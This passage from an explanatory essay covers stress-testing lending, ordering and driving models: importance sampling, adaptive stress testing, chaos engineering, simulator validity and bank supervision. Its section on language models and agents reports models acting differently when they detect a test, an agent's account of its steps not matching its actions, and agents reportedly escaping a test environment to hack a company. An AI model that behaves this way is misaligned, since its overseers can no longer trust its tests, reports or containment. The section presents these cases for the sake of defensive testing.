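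This defence is weaker for a decision model than for a bank. Extra capital helps a lender survive its model's bad decisions, but it does not stop the model from making them. An imaginary crisis has a comparable benefit only if the firm uses the test to set protections that work whatever the cause, such as a daily ceiling on approvals. If the firm only files the estimated loss in a report, the test may well be as futile as Hughes says.

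### Scenarios drafted by language models

A language model can draft hundreds of scenarios in an afternoon. This would help if the drafts went beyond what the firm's own staff would have written, but there is reason to doubt that they will. The models' training text contains far more about the crises of 2008 and 2020 than about crises that never happened. The experiments on memorised economic data also show that some models easily reproduce the past.

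Scenarios with different stories can have very similar numbers, even when people write them. The ECB's 110 banks wrote about many different events, but the ECB could sort the results into four broad groups by growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. A tester should therefore compare the drafts' values as well as their stories.

Suppose a firm asks a language model for 200 scenarios and records whether each of five variables rises or falls in each one. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. If 150 of the scenarios have rising unemployment with falling output, house prices, inflation and interest rates, those 150 are variations on one ordinary recession. If the firm's staff covered nine patterns in a workshop and the language model covered seven of the same nine, the model added no new patterns. If it covered fifteen, the firm should check whether the new ones make sense, since 200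 random scenarios would cover nearly all 32.

The tester can also give the language model a narrower task, such as proposing causes for a given failure in a reverse stress test. The prompt would exclude housing crashes, pandemics and any other event already on the firm's list. Staff would then trace how each cause would lead to the failure and set the scenario's values themselves. A language model's draft may be fluent enough that readers miss a contradiction, such as a card network that has failed in one paragraph and processes refunds in the next.

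## Searching for failures by simulation

People who write scenarios can include only the events they think of. A computer can generate thousands of conditions, run the decision model in each and record where it fails. This can expose failures nobody would have thought to include, such as those caused by a series of small disturbances that are each harmless alone. Most of the methods come from aviation and self-driving vehicles, where real failures kill people and a convincing safety record can take hundreds of millions of miles to build.

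### Random simulation

Monte Carlo simulation, the simplest method, draws conditions at random from an assumed distribution and counts the failures. Suppose software steers a ferry through a narrow channel, and the crosswind z, in standard deviations, follows a standard normal distribution, with positive values from the west and negative values from the east. The ferry runs aground if z is above 4, which has a probability p of 3.2 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know p and wants to estimate it.

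If the ferry has a probability p of running aground in each run, n runs produce about np groundings, and the relative error of the estimate of p is roughly 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires 100 groundings, or about 3.2 million runs. At ten seconds a run, that would take one computer a year. A tester who stopped after 2,000 runs would have a 94% chance of seeing no groundings.

### Importance sampling

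Importance sampling draws the conditions from a different distribution, one that makes failures common, and then corrects for the change. Here the tester could draw z from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that about half the runs end in a grounding. Each grounding then counts as less than one failure. Its weight is the density of z under the real distribution divided by its density under the new one:

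e^(−z²/2) ÷ e^(−(z − 4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4z)

A grounding at z = 4 counts as about 1/3,000 of a failure, and one at z = 5 as about 1/163,000. The estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. The variance of a single run's contribution is about 4.5p², so the relative error after n runs is √(4.5/n). The error falls to 10% after about 450 runs, which take 75 minutes instead of a year.

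A poor choice of distribution can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose an equally strong wind from the east would also ground the ferry, so the true probability is 6.3 in 100,000. A distribution centred on 4 will practically never produce a z below −4. The tester would still get 3.2 in 100,000, half the true figure, and would calculate an error of only about 10% because the runs would include none of the failures caused by east wind.

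Shifting the distribution too far into the tail is also a mistake. If the tester centres it on 8, nearly every run ends in a grounding. But 99% of real groundings would happen at a z between 4 and 5, and there is a 55% chance that none of 450 runs has a wind in that range. In that case, the estimate averages less than 1% of the true probability. The tester can guard against this by drawing a tenth of the runs from the original distribution and adjusting the weights for the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 10. The tester can also repeat the calculation with different centres and check whether the estimates agree.

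Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge of where the failures are. As *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains, it splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the ferry, 2.3% of winds exceed 2 standard deviations, 5.9% of those exceed 3, and 2.3% of those exceed 4. The product is again 3.2 in 100,000, but each stage is common enough to estimate with a few thousand runs. The tester starts each stage from the runs that exceeded the previous threshold. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers in the driving industry said that they already use such methods, but that these struggle when a scenario has many variables.

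### Adaptive stress testing

The ferry has one variable, whereas two aircraft on a collision course may each turn, climb or change speed at every second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the objective as

maximise p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × … × p(x_T|s_T), provided that the run ends in failure

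where x_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t is the state of the simulation at that step, and T is the last step at which a disturbance occurs. The disturbances might be gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the actions are disturbances. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density, so a less probable disturbance earns less. A run that ends in failure gets a fixed bonus, and any other run gets a penalty equal to its distance from failure, such as the shortest distance between the two aircraft. Because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of the densities, the most likely failure earns the highest total reward, provided the bonus is large enough. The distance penalty lets the program make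 progress before it has found any failure.

A supermarket could use the same reward to test its ordering model. Suppose shelves go empty if demand is 4 standard deviations above the forecast on one day, or 2 standard deviations above it on three days in a row. If daily forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, and demand matches the forecast on the days before and after the single spike, the densities of the two three-day sequences are proportional to e^(−4²/2) = e^(−8) and e^(−3 × 2²/2) = e^(−6). The three busy days are about seven times as likely as the single spike, though staff writing scenarios would probably think of the spike first.

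Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of a possible collision and instruct them to climb or descend. They defined failure as a near collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran one search from each of 100 two-aircraft starting positions, all chosen to make a near collision likely, and 18 of the searches found one. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches did. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

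In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system told all three pilots to hold the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, so finding it gives some confidence in the method but wasn't a discovery.

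Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for cases in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 cases in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. A firm could use this method before replacing a model, since a new version that is better on average may still fail where the old one did not.

When a search finds nothing, either no failure is possible from that starting position or the program missed one. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true of the other 82 two-aircraft positions. The method also does not estimate how often failures occur, because it looks only for the single most likely path to failure.

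Testers have applied the method to other aviation software too. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that the method found a predicted turn that continued about 3 nautical miles past where it should have ended.

### Results on automated driving

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simple driving model as it approached a pedestrian crossing. They found collisions in all three layouts, but in two the pedestrian was to blame. The third exposed a real fault in the model, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, confirm that the method tends to find collisions that no driver could avoid and to find the same type repeatedly. They found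 a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Koren and colleagues suggest redefining failure as a collision for which the car is responsible, though someone then has to write rules for assigning blame.

Commercial driving software is much harder to make fail. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. They added errors only to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate.

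After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. The rate was this high because the program had learned to choose harmful errors, so it doesn't estimate how often the truck would really collide. The collisions were also much alike. Warner and colleagues compared this with a method based on a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators. They repeatedly retrained the model on the errors that brought the truck closest to a collision. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable under the assumed errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. The other five were failures of the planning software, which makes them more useful to its developers than hundreds of similar, unlikely collisions.

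Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University co-authored all four papers by Lee, Koren, Corso and Warner, so tests by unconnected groups would make the evidence much stronger. But the truck result is good evidence that the method works on software that random simulation cannot break.

A tester should count each type of failure separately and note which failures the system could have prevented. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, one well-known driving benchmark includes many failures that were not the tested car's fault, and adds up results from ordinary and critical situations without giving how often each occurs on real roads. Near misses are also worth recording. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that starts from simulations in which the car nearly failed and makes small, realistic changes to see whether the car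 then fails.

### Generated environments and synthetic data

Traditional driving simulators contain roads and objects that engineers built by hand or reconstructed from recorded drives. Newer ones use generative models to produce the scenery and sensor readings. In March 2025, Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, described one such model called GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras around a car.

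In February, Waymo (2026) described its own version, the Waymo World Model. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, then trained it further to generate readings from lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company says this lets it explore situations its cars have never encountered.

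One of those situations soon occurred on a real road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down, then drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit (ABC7 News, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and restricted where they could drive in bad weather while it worked on a full remedy (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). It is unclear whether Waymo had simulated floods on faster roads. In November, it issued another recall after cars drove into closed freeway lanes, which are far more common than tornadoes (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles. Simulation did not prevent these two failures, though it may well have prevented many others.

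Testers can also alter real data. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* describes the company's free toolkit for adding blur, haze or sensor noise to existing images in measured steps. The tester plots accuracy against the amount of haze to see where accuracy collapses. Since the objects in each picture haven't changed, the tester already knows the correct answers. But if the tester halves a loan applicant's income, nobody knows whether that person would still have repaid.

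A generator can also produce entirely synthetic records by learning the patterns in real ones. The lender could generate 10 million synthetic loans from its 100,000 real ones, which might help it test rare combinations of age, job and debt. But the synthetic loans would all reflect the same calm years, so the lender would still have to add the defaults of a slump by hand.

### Chaos engineering

Software engineers sometimes deliberately cause failures in a live service instead of a simulator. Netflix popularised this practice, called chaos engineering, after it moved its video service to rented cloud computers around 2010. Its Chaos Monkey program shut down servers at random during working hours, when staff were available to fix any problems. Because any server could be shut down, engineers had to design services that would keep running without it.

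A good reason to search for failures deliberately is that ordinary software tests give error-handling code little exercise. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examines how often tests trigger errors in the functions that can raise them. Half of those functions raised an error in at most 10% of the calls the tests made to them. Bugs in the code that handles these errors can therefore remain until a real emergency.

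A supermarket could run such an experiment on its ordering model:

1. Choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of products in stock.
2. Predict what will happen. If the sales feed stops, the system should switch to last week's orders within ten minutes.
3. Cut the feed to two shops out of 500, and compare them with similar shops that still have it.
4. Restore the feed at once if the share in stock falls by more than 2 percentage points.
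5. Fix whatever failed, then repeat the experiment with more shops.

Deliberately introducing faults into a live system gives direct evidence about how it behaves, including parts that its engineers had forgotten. It also exposes real customers to the fault, so it suits problems that staff can reverse within minutes. Some events cannot be staged, such as closing a country's restaurants to test a lending model. Experiments on systems that can injure people belong in a simulator or on a closed track.

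### The gap between simulator and world

A simulator contains only what comes from its makers or its data, so even a perfect search cannot find a failure whose cause is missing. Warner and colleagues varied only the perceived position of one vehicle, so no number of runs could have revealed a problem with worn tyres. A simulator that tests one car at a time would also miss a failure like the one in 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco stalled many driverless taxis at once. Simulated markets of AI traders have the same weakness if their makers leave out a type of trader.

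Omissions from a simulator can also create failures that would not happen in practice. Lee and colleagues left out the earlier warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, and concluded that some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results were even rarer in practice than their model implied. They also assumed that every pilot obeys the first instruction after exactly five seconds, so they could not test what happens when a pilot reacts late or disobeys, as real pilots may.

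Generative models are trained on far more scenes than engineers could build by hand, which weakens the objection somewhat. They can generate a flood that no test car ever drove through. But the flood can look realistic even if the simulated water reflects a laser incorrectly or lifts a car at the wrong depth. These details are harder to check for rarer events because there are fewer real recordings to compare them with.

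*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on how well simulated failures predict real ones. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a California test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe. The car and the pedestrian followed broadly similar paths in simulation and on the track, but measures such as the closest distance between them differed.

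These results are encouraging, but with only eight runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The runs also covered a single low-speed manoeuvre, on a track that the researchers had scanned down to the cracks in its surface. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, warns that failures in a simulator still often do not carry over to the real system. Their method uses the simulator's results to choose a few tests on the target system, then uses the results of those tests to choose the next ones. In tasks that included driving and walking robots, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

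The easiest way to check a simulator is to replay real incidents. If Waymo's simulator recreates the flooded road in Texas and the simulated car stops safely with the old software, the simulation is missing something important. Testers can also run the same disturbances through a second simulator built by a different team. A failure that appears in both simulators is more believable, though both may leave out the same thing, especially if they were trained on the same videos.

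A tester can also try to bound the gap between the simulated and real failure rates. Suppose the tester picks n simulated runs at random, repeats them in the real world, and gets the same outcome every time. By the rule of three, the simulator is wrong in at most 3/n of cases at 95% confidence, so the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by at most 3/n. With 300 matching runs, the bound is 1 percentage point, which is useful if the simulated failure rate is 5%. For the ferry, that bound is more than 300 times the estimated failure rate, and the tester would need about 95,000 matching voyages to reduce it to the size of the estimate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, offer a more formal way to reason about how far simulated and real results agree, but describe it as only a first step.

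The problem is often smaller for a decision model, because the tester can run the actual software and has to simulate only its surroundings. If a search finds that the lender's model approves applicants whose income field is blank, the tester can confirm the fault in minutes by sending such an application to a copy of the live system. But a finding that shoppers will empty the shelves after two days without bread depends on how someone programmed the simulated shoppers to behave.

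## Running the test and acting on the result

A firm that finds a serious failure in its model has to decide whether to change the model, restrict its use or accept the risk. Staff can make this decision more fairly if they agreed before the test on what would count as a failure.

### Before the test

Suppose a lender with £1bn of loans has a £60m buffer to absorb a year's losses from defaults, and wants to decide whether its credit model may keep approving loans without human review. Staff first write down that decision and the largest loss the lender can accept, £60m. They also choose a lower figure, say £45m, above which they will investigate further. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, says in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that setting such thresholds in advance is generally better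 than judging the results afterwards. A developer who already knows that the loss came to £62m can usually find a reason to raise the limit to £65m.

The testers then freeze the model. For the lender, this means keeping a copy of the fitted model, the approval cut-off, the data feeds and any manual corrections staff make to the output. If someone changes the cut-off halfway through the test, the earlier and later results come from different models.

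The testers should also record what the firm uses the model for. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. A model built for £5,000 personal loans may now set limits on business credit cards. A test on personal loans would then miss the riskier use. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) asks British banks to keep an inventory of all their models, including those in development or retired. Testers can also use a good inventory to see which other models depend on this one's output.

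### A lender's test

The lender expects 3% of its loans by value to default in a normal year. It loses 60% of each defaulted loan and recovers the rest, so its expected loss is

£1bn × 3% × 60% = £18m

In the scenario, unemployment rises to 12%. The lender's model puts the default rate at 5%, which gives a loss of £30m. That is half the buffer, so the lender appears to pass easily.

The testers now run the same scenario through a simple rival model. If defaults tripled in the worst slump on record, for example, the rival model could assume that they will triple again, to 9%. The testers also raise the assumed loss on each default from 60% to 75%, because the lender may recover only 25p in the pound if many borrowers default at once.

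| Case | Default rate | Loss on each default | Total loss | Remaining buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3% | 60% | £18m | £42m |
| Slump, lender's model | 5% | 60% | £30m | £30m |
| Slump, rival model and lower recoveries | 9% | 75% | £67.5m | −£7.5m |

A gap of 4 percentage points needs an explanation. The rival may be wrong, since borrowers in the earlier slump may have had more debt, but the testers should check whether the lender's model stops responding to unemployment beyond the range of its training data.

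The Financial Stability Board points out that a rival model is most useful if it uses different data or a different method. It describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

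The lender can also work backwards from the buffer. It runs out when the default rate multiplied by the loss on each default reaches 6%, since 6% of £1bn is £60m. With a 75% loss on each default, that happens at a default rate of 8%. With a 60% loss, it happens at 10%. If recoveries are poor, the buffer would therefore run out if the lender's model were 3 points too low, and judging by the rival, it could be 4 points too low.

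These figures assume that the loan book stays the same size. If the model approves another £100m of similar loans during the slump, the worst-case loss rises by £6.75m. The testers should therefore run new applications through the model as well as estimating losses on existing loans.

### A retailer's test

A retailer holds 15,000 units of a product, sells 1,000 a day and receives new stock 10 days after ordering. If it orders today, the number of days with empty shelves is

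delivery time − stock ÷ daily demand

when this is above zero. Normally the stock lasts 15 days and the delivery arrives with five days to spare. If demand triples, the stock lasts only five days and the shelves are empty for five. If delivery takes 20 days but demand stays normal, the shelves are also empty for five days. When both happen together, they are empty for 15 days, and customers go without 45,000 units.

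A retailer that tested the two shocks separately and added the results would expect 10 empty days. This is too few because the higher demand continues throughout the longer wait. Working backwards shows that the retailer runs out whenever daily demand multiplied by delivery time exceeds 15,000. With the normal 10-day delivery, it can cope with a 50% rise in demand.

The calculation also assumes that the retailer orders enough. If its model bases orders on the average of the last seven days' sales, as the supermarket's bread model did, the retailer will order nothing at the end of day 12, because the shelves will have been empty for seven days. This fault is worth fixing even if demand never triples.

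### Recording failures and accepting the risk

For each failure, the testers record the model version, the inputs, the decision and the resulting loss. They rerun the case to see whether the failure recurs, then name someone to deal with it and set a deadline. They should group failures by cause. If 400 bad approvals all come from a blank income field, the lender has one fault to fix, and reporting 400 failures would be misleading.

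The person who accepts the remaining risk should not be the model's developer or a sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who have enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Standing is probably the hardest to secure, because a junior validator may be right about a flaw in a model that brings in a third of the bank's profit and still be overruled.

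The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests giving validators different managers and incentives from developers, or having an independent party review the test results. It also expects the board to set the bank's appetite for model risk and appoint a senior manager accountable for managing it. The lender could let its head of credit accept stressed losses of up to £45m, and its risk committee losses of up to £60m. Above that, the board would have to provide more capital or restrict the model. Each acceptance should have an end date, because a six-month acceptance can otherwise last for years.

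### Responses to a failed test

The lender could enlarge its buffer by £7.5m, which would cost £750,000 a year if capital costs 10% a year. Or it could keep the £60m buffer and lend less. At a loss rate of 6.75%, £60m covers losses on a book of £889m, so the lender would have to cut its lending by £111m, or 11%. If each pound of loans earns 4p a year after costs, it would give up about £4.4m a year. The larger buffer is much cheaper, but the model would go on making the same bad loans. A narrower limit, such as human review for applicants in the industries where the test found most of the losses, may be better value.

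For the retailer, a larger buffer looks like poor value. The retailer would need 45,000 extra units to get through the 20 days. If each unit costs £4 to buy and 20% of that a year to store and finance, the extra units cost £36,000 a year. If the profit on each unit is £1, the shortage costs £45,000 in lost profit. The extra units would pay for themselves only if such a shortage happened in at least four years out of five. A limit on purchases, or a second supplier who can deliver faster, would probably be cheaper. The answer changes if the product is insulin, because lost profit is then a small part of the harm.

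Expert adjustments are quick and can allow for risks that do not appear in the data. The lender's staff might add 4 percentage points to every borrower's default probability in a slump. This would correct the loss forecast, but a lender that approves the safest 10,000 applicants each quarter would still approve the same people. To change the approvals, the staff have to raise the estimates for particular groups or tighten the cut-off. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to have procedures for independent review of such adjustments. This is sensible because managers can also use expert judgement to make losses look lower.

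A fallback needs its own test under the same scenario. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and its fallback is manual review by 20 staff, who can each handle 15 a day. They would review 300, and the backlog would grow by 700 a day. A simpler model would be faster, but it may rely on the same outdated payslips.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it takes the longest and helps little if the new data also contain no slump. After retraining, the testers have to repeat the whole test on the new model, including some scenarios the developers have not seen.

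Withdrawing the model makes sense when none of these measures brings the loss within the limit at a reasonable cost. The firm then loses whatever the model was earning or saving. The Financial Stability Board notes that adjustments, closer human oversight and limits on use are often temporary, lasting until a firm can fix the underlying problem. A lender that is still adding 4 points by hand after three years has in effect built a second model, which may never have been validated.

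### Monitoring the tested range

A test result applies only to conditions similar to those tested, so the firm needs to know when conditions no longer match. The testers can list the range they covered for each input and set an alarm for values outside it. They should do the same for combinations of inputs. Suppose the lender has tested unemployment of 12% with interest rates of 1%, and unemployment of 4% with interest rates of 7%. If unemployment reaches 11% and interest rates reach 6%, each figure is within its tested range, but the lender has never tested a similar combination.

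An alarm also has to leave time to act. Suppose a third of the lender's loans by value fall due each year, or about £28m a month. Even if the lender stopped all new lending, it would need four months to shrink its book by £111m. If the expected default rate can rise by half a percentage point a month, it could rise by 2 points over those four months, so the lender should set the alarm at 6% or lower, not at the 8% breaking point. The lender also has to track a measure that moves faster than defaults, such as the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

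It is better to monitor a few measures closely connected to the failures found in the test than to set alarms on many inputs. If a firm monitors 50 inputs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, independently of the others, at least one will go off on about 40% of days, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. For the retailer, the obvious measure is whether the remaining stock will last until the next delivery.

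Staff who overrule the model can give an early warning too. The Financial Stability Board recommends tracking these overrides and looking for patterns. If loan officers normally reject 2% of the model's approvals but reject 10% one week, they may have noticed something that the inputs don't show. The board also recommends assigning the monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the model.

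A model can become more important without changing. For example, a bank may have skipped a full test of a model because it covered only £5m of loans. The Federal Reserve advises banks to monitor the conditions under which such a model would become important, which might simply mean setting an alarm for when the total value of those loans reaches £50m.

### Testing language models and agents

Because a language model's answers can vary between attempts, testers need to run each case many times. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to read storm claims and recommend whether to pay them, and on one claim it gives a disastrous answer 5% of the time. A single run will miss the fault 95% of the time. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of finding it, and the insurer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. Testing 40 such claims 59 times each takes 2,360 runs.

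Small changes in wording can also change the answer considerably, so the testers should rephrase each claim as well as repeat it. According to an example from the Financial Stability Board, runs should also take place hours or days apart, to check that the answers stay similar over time.

An agent's errors can accumulate from one action to the next. If each of 20 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82%. A test that checks only the final result can also miss a bad step. For example, an ordering agent could pass a test of stock levels by buying from a supplier the retailer has banned. The testers therefore need a log of every action, including each database the agent opened. They should not rely on the agent's own explanation, because the steps a language model describes may differ from those it took.

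Many firms rent these models from a vendor, which makes it hard to freeze the version. A firm can ask for a fixed version and a contract that requires notice of changes, but the vendor may still retire the old model. A cheap precaution is to keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them regularly. Suppose the insurer has 200 cases, and after an update 14 answers change from right to wrong and four change from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The insurer therefore has good reason to investigate before letting the new version handle claims. If it cannot get enough information from the vendor, it can restrict the model to low-risk work. It also needs another provider or a manual process in case the service stops.

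Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Simpler software has caused the same problem. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their emissions only during the test. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

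A firm can make its tests harder for an agent to recognise as tests by using real past cases with realistic names and amounts. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in live work. If the agent asks for approval before 98% of large payments in tests but only 85% in live work, and the payments are of similar kinds, the test results are too optimistic. This comparison works only for situations that occur often enough in live work, which rules out most stress-test conditions.

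Agents also need to be isolated during a test. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A retailer testing an ordering agent should give it a simulated supplier, passwords that do not work on live systems and no internet access. The retailer should also keep the logs where the agent cannot edit them. However, a more isolated environment is often less realistic, which makes it easier for the agent to recognise the test.

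A gradual release can help resolve this conflict. The retailer first runs the agent on live information without carrying out its orders, then lets it place small orders with human approval, and raises the limit as evidence accumulates. In one of the Financial Stability Board's examples, a firm bars an agent from all financial transactions until the firm has tested it further, including by having reviewers try to persuade it to exceed its authority. Other recommended controls include requiring two approvals for payments above a set value and giving the agent no direct access to payment systems, and some firms will also want a kill switch.

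### What supervisors ask

SR 26-2, the American guidance of April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. It recommends that banks match their checks to each model's importance and complexity, and is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets. It isn't binding. The Federal Reserve and its partners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

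The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so banks have to rely on their general risk management for those systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about agents themselves. The complaint seems fair, although a bank could voluntarily apply most of the guidance's principles to an agent. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of these systems.

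Britain's rules are broader in some ways and narrower in others. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to models built with any technology, including vendors' models. Its definition of a model covers qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model that sorts loan applications would probably qualify. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying the relevant parts to complex fixed rules that strongly affect business decisions. The American definition excludes many such rules. But SS1/23 covers banks, building societies and certain investment firms only if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It doesn't cover insurers, credit unions or many smaller lenders.

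SS1/23 also puts more pressure on managers by requiring each firm to assess itself against the principles at least once a year, plan how to correct any shortcomings and report its progress to the board. In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* extended this self-assessment to these firms' stress-test models, which previously had a separate self-assessment. This matters because a faulty stress-test model can make a dangerous loan book look safe. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services* reports that the British regulators intended to build on the principles for AI in 2026.

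The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices give more detail on testing AI than the American guidance does. They list stress testing alongside accuracy, stability and performance in new conditions. The board offers them as options, not as an international standard. Each firm still chooses its own scenarios and the loss it will accept, as it does under the American guidance, so a bank could follow the practices and still run a very mild test.

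The board published its final version on 15 October 2026, after the consultation that began in June. According to CNA, the final version strengthened the advice on agents. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes its warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that gives its ordering agent access to the payment system should therefore test the agent again, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

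American bank examiners began asking about AI before they had a framework for it. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that examiners wanted to know how banks used AI in lending, whether they had kill switches and what they would do if a system failed. By October, examiners were also asking what limits banks placed on AI agents and whether they could trace an agent's decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

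On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for examining "super intelligence", which it defines to include ordinary generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists considerations such as testing whether controls work, keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse the harm it has done. The framework partly fills the gap left in April, but it applies only to banks the OCC supervises and creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that examiners should not treat these systems as a separate category of risk. A bank can therefore test its lending agent as part of its ordinary work on credit and operational risk.

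The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, has asked for comments on its technology examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants to know how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. A bank that wrote down its loss limit before the test and kept a full record of the failures would have some useful evidence to show examiners.

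## Testing how many AI systems react together

A test of one firm's decision model usually holds prices, suppliers and other firms fixed. If many firms use similar models, their combined reaction can move a price or overload a supplier, and all the models can fail together even though each one passed its own test.

### A selling spiral

Suppose ten funds each hold £100m of the same shares, bought with £20m of their own capital and £80m of borrowed money. Each fund's model keeps the fund's holdings at or below five times its capital. Every £40m of sales lowers the share price by 1%. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%.

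1. Each fund's shares are now worth £98m. It still owes £80m, so its capital has shrunk to £18m.
2. Five times £18m is £90m, so the fund is over its limit and the model sells £8m of shares.
3. The ten funds sell £80m between them, which pushes the price down another 2%.
4. Each fund now has shares worth £88.2m and capital of £16.2m. Its new limit is £81m, so it sells another £7.2m and the price falls by a further 1.8%.

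The later falls are smaller, and the price ends about 10% below where it started. Each fund has lost £8.3m, or 41% of its capital. If only one fund had followed this rule, its first sale would have moved the price by 0.2%, and it would have lost about £2.2m in all. Each fund would also get this result if it tested its model alone.

With twenty such funds in the same market, the price would fall by a third and each fund would lose more than 90% of its capital. Doubling the number of funds more than triples the fall, so the result depends heavily on how many others follow a similar rule. A fund can't find that number in its own data or obtain its rivals' models, but it can simulate a market that contains ten or twenty copies of its own model. It can then change the rule, for example by spreading sales over a week, and see how much smaller the fall becomes. This test is probably too pessimistic,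 because real rivals differ and other investors start buying once shares look cheap.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Many quantitative hedge funds use models to buy shares that look cheap and bet against shares that look expensive, so that movements in the whole market roughly cancel out. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many of these funds lost heavily, even though the American market rose on the first two days.

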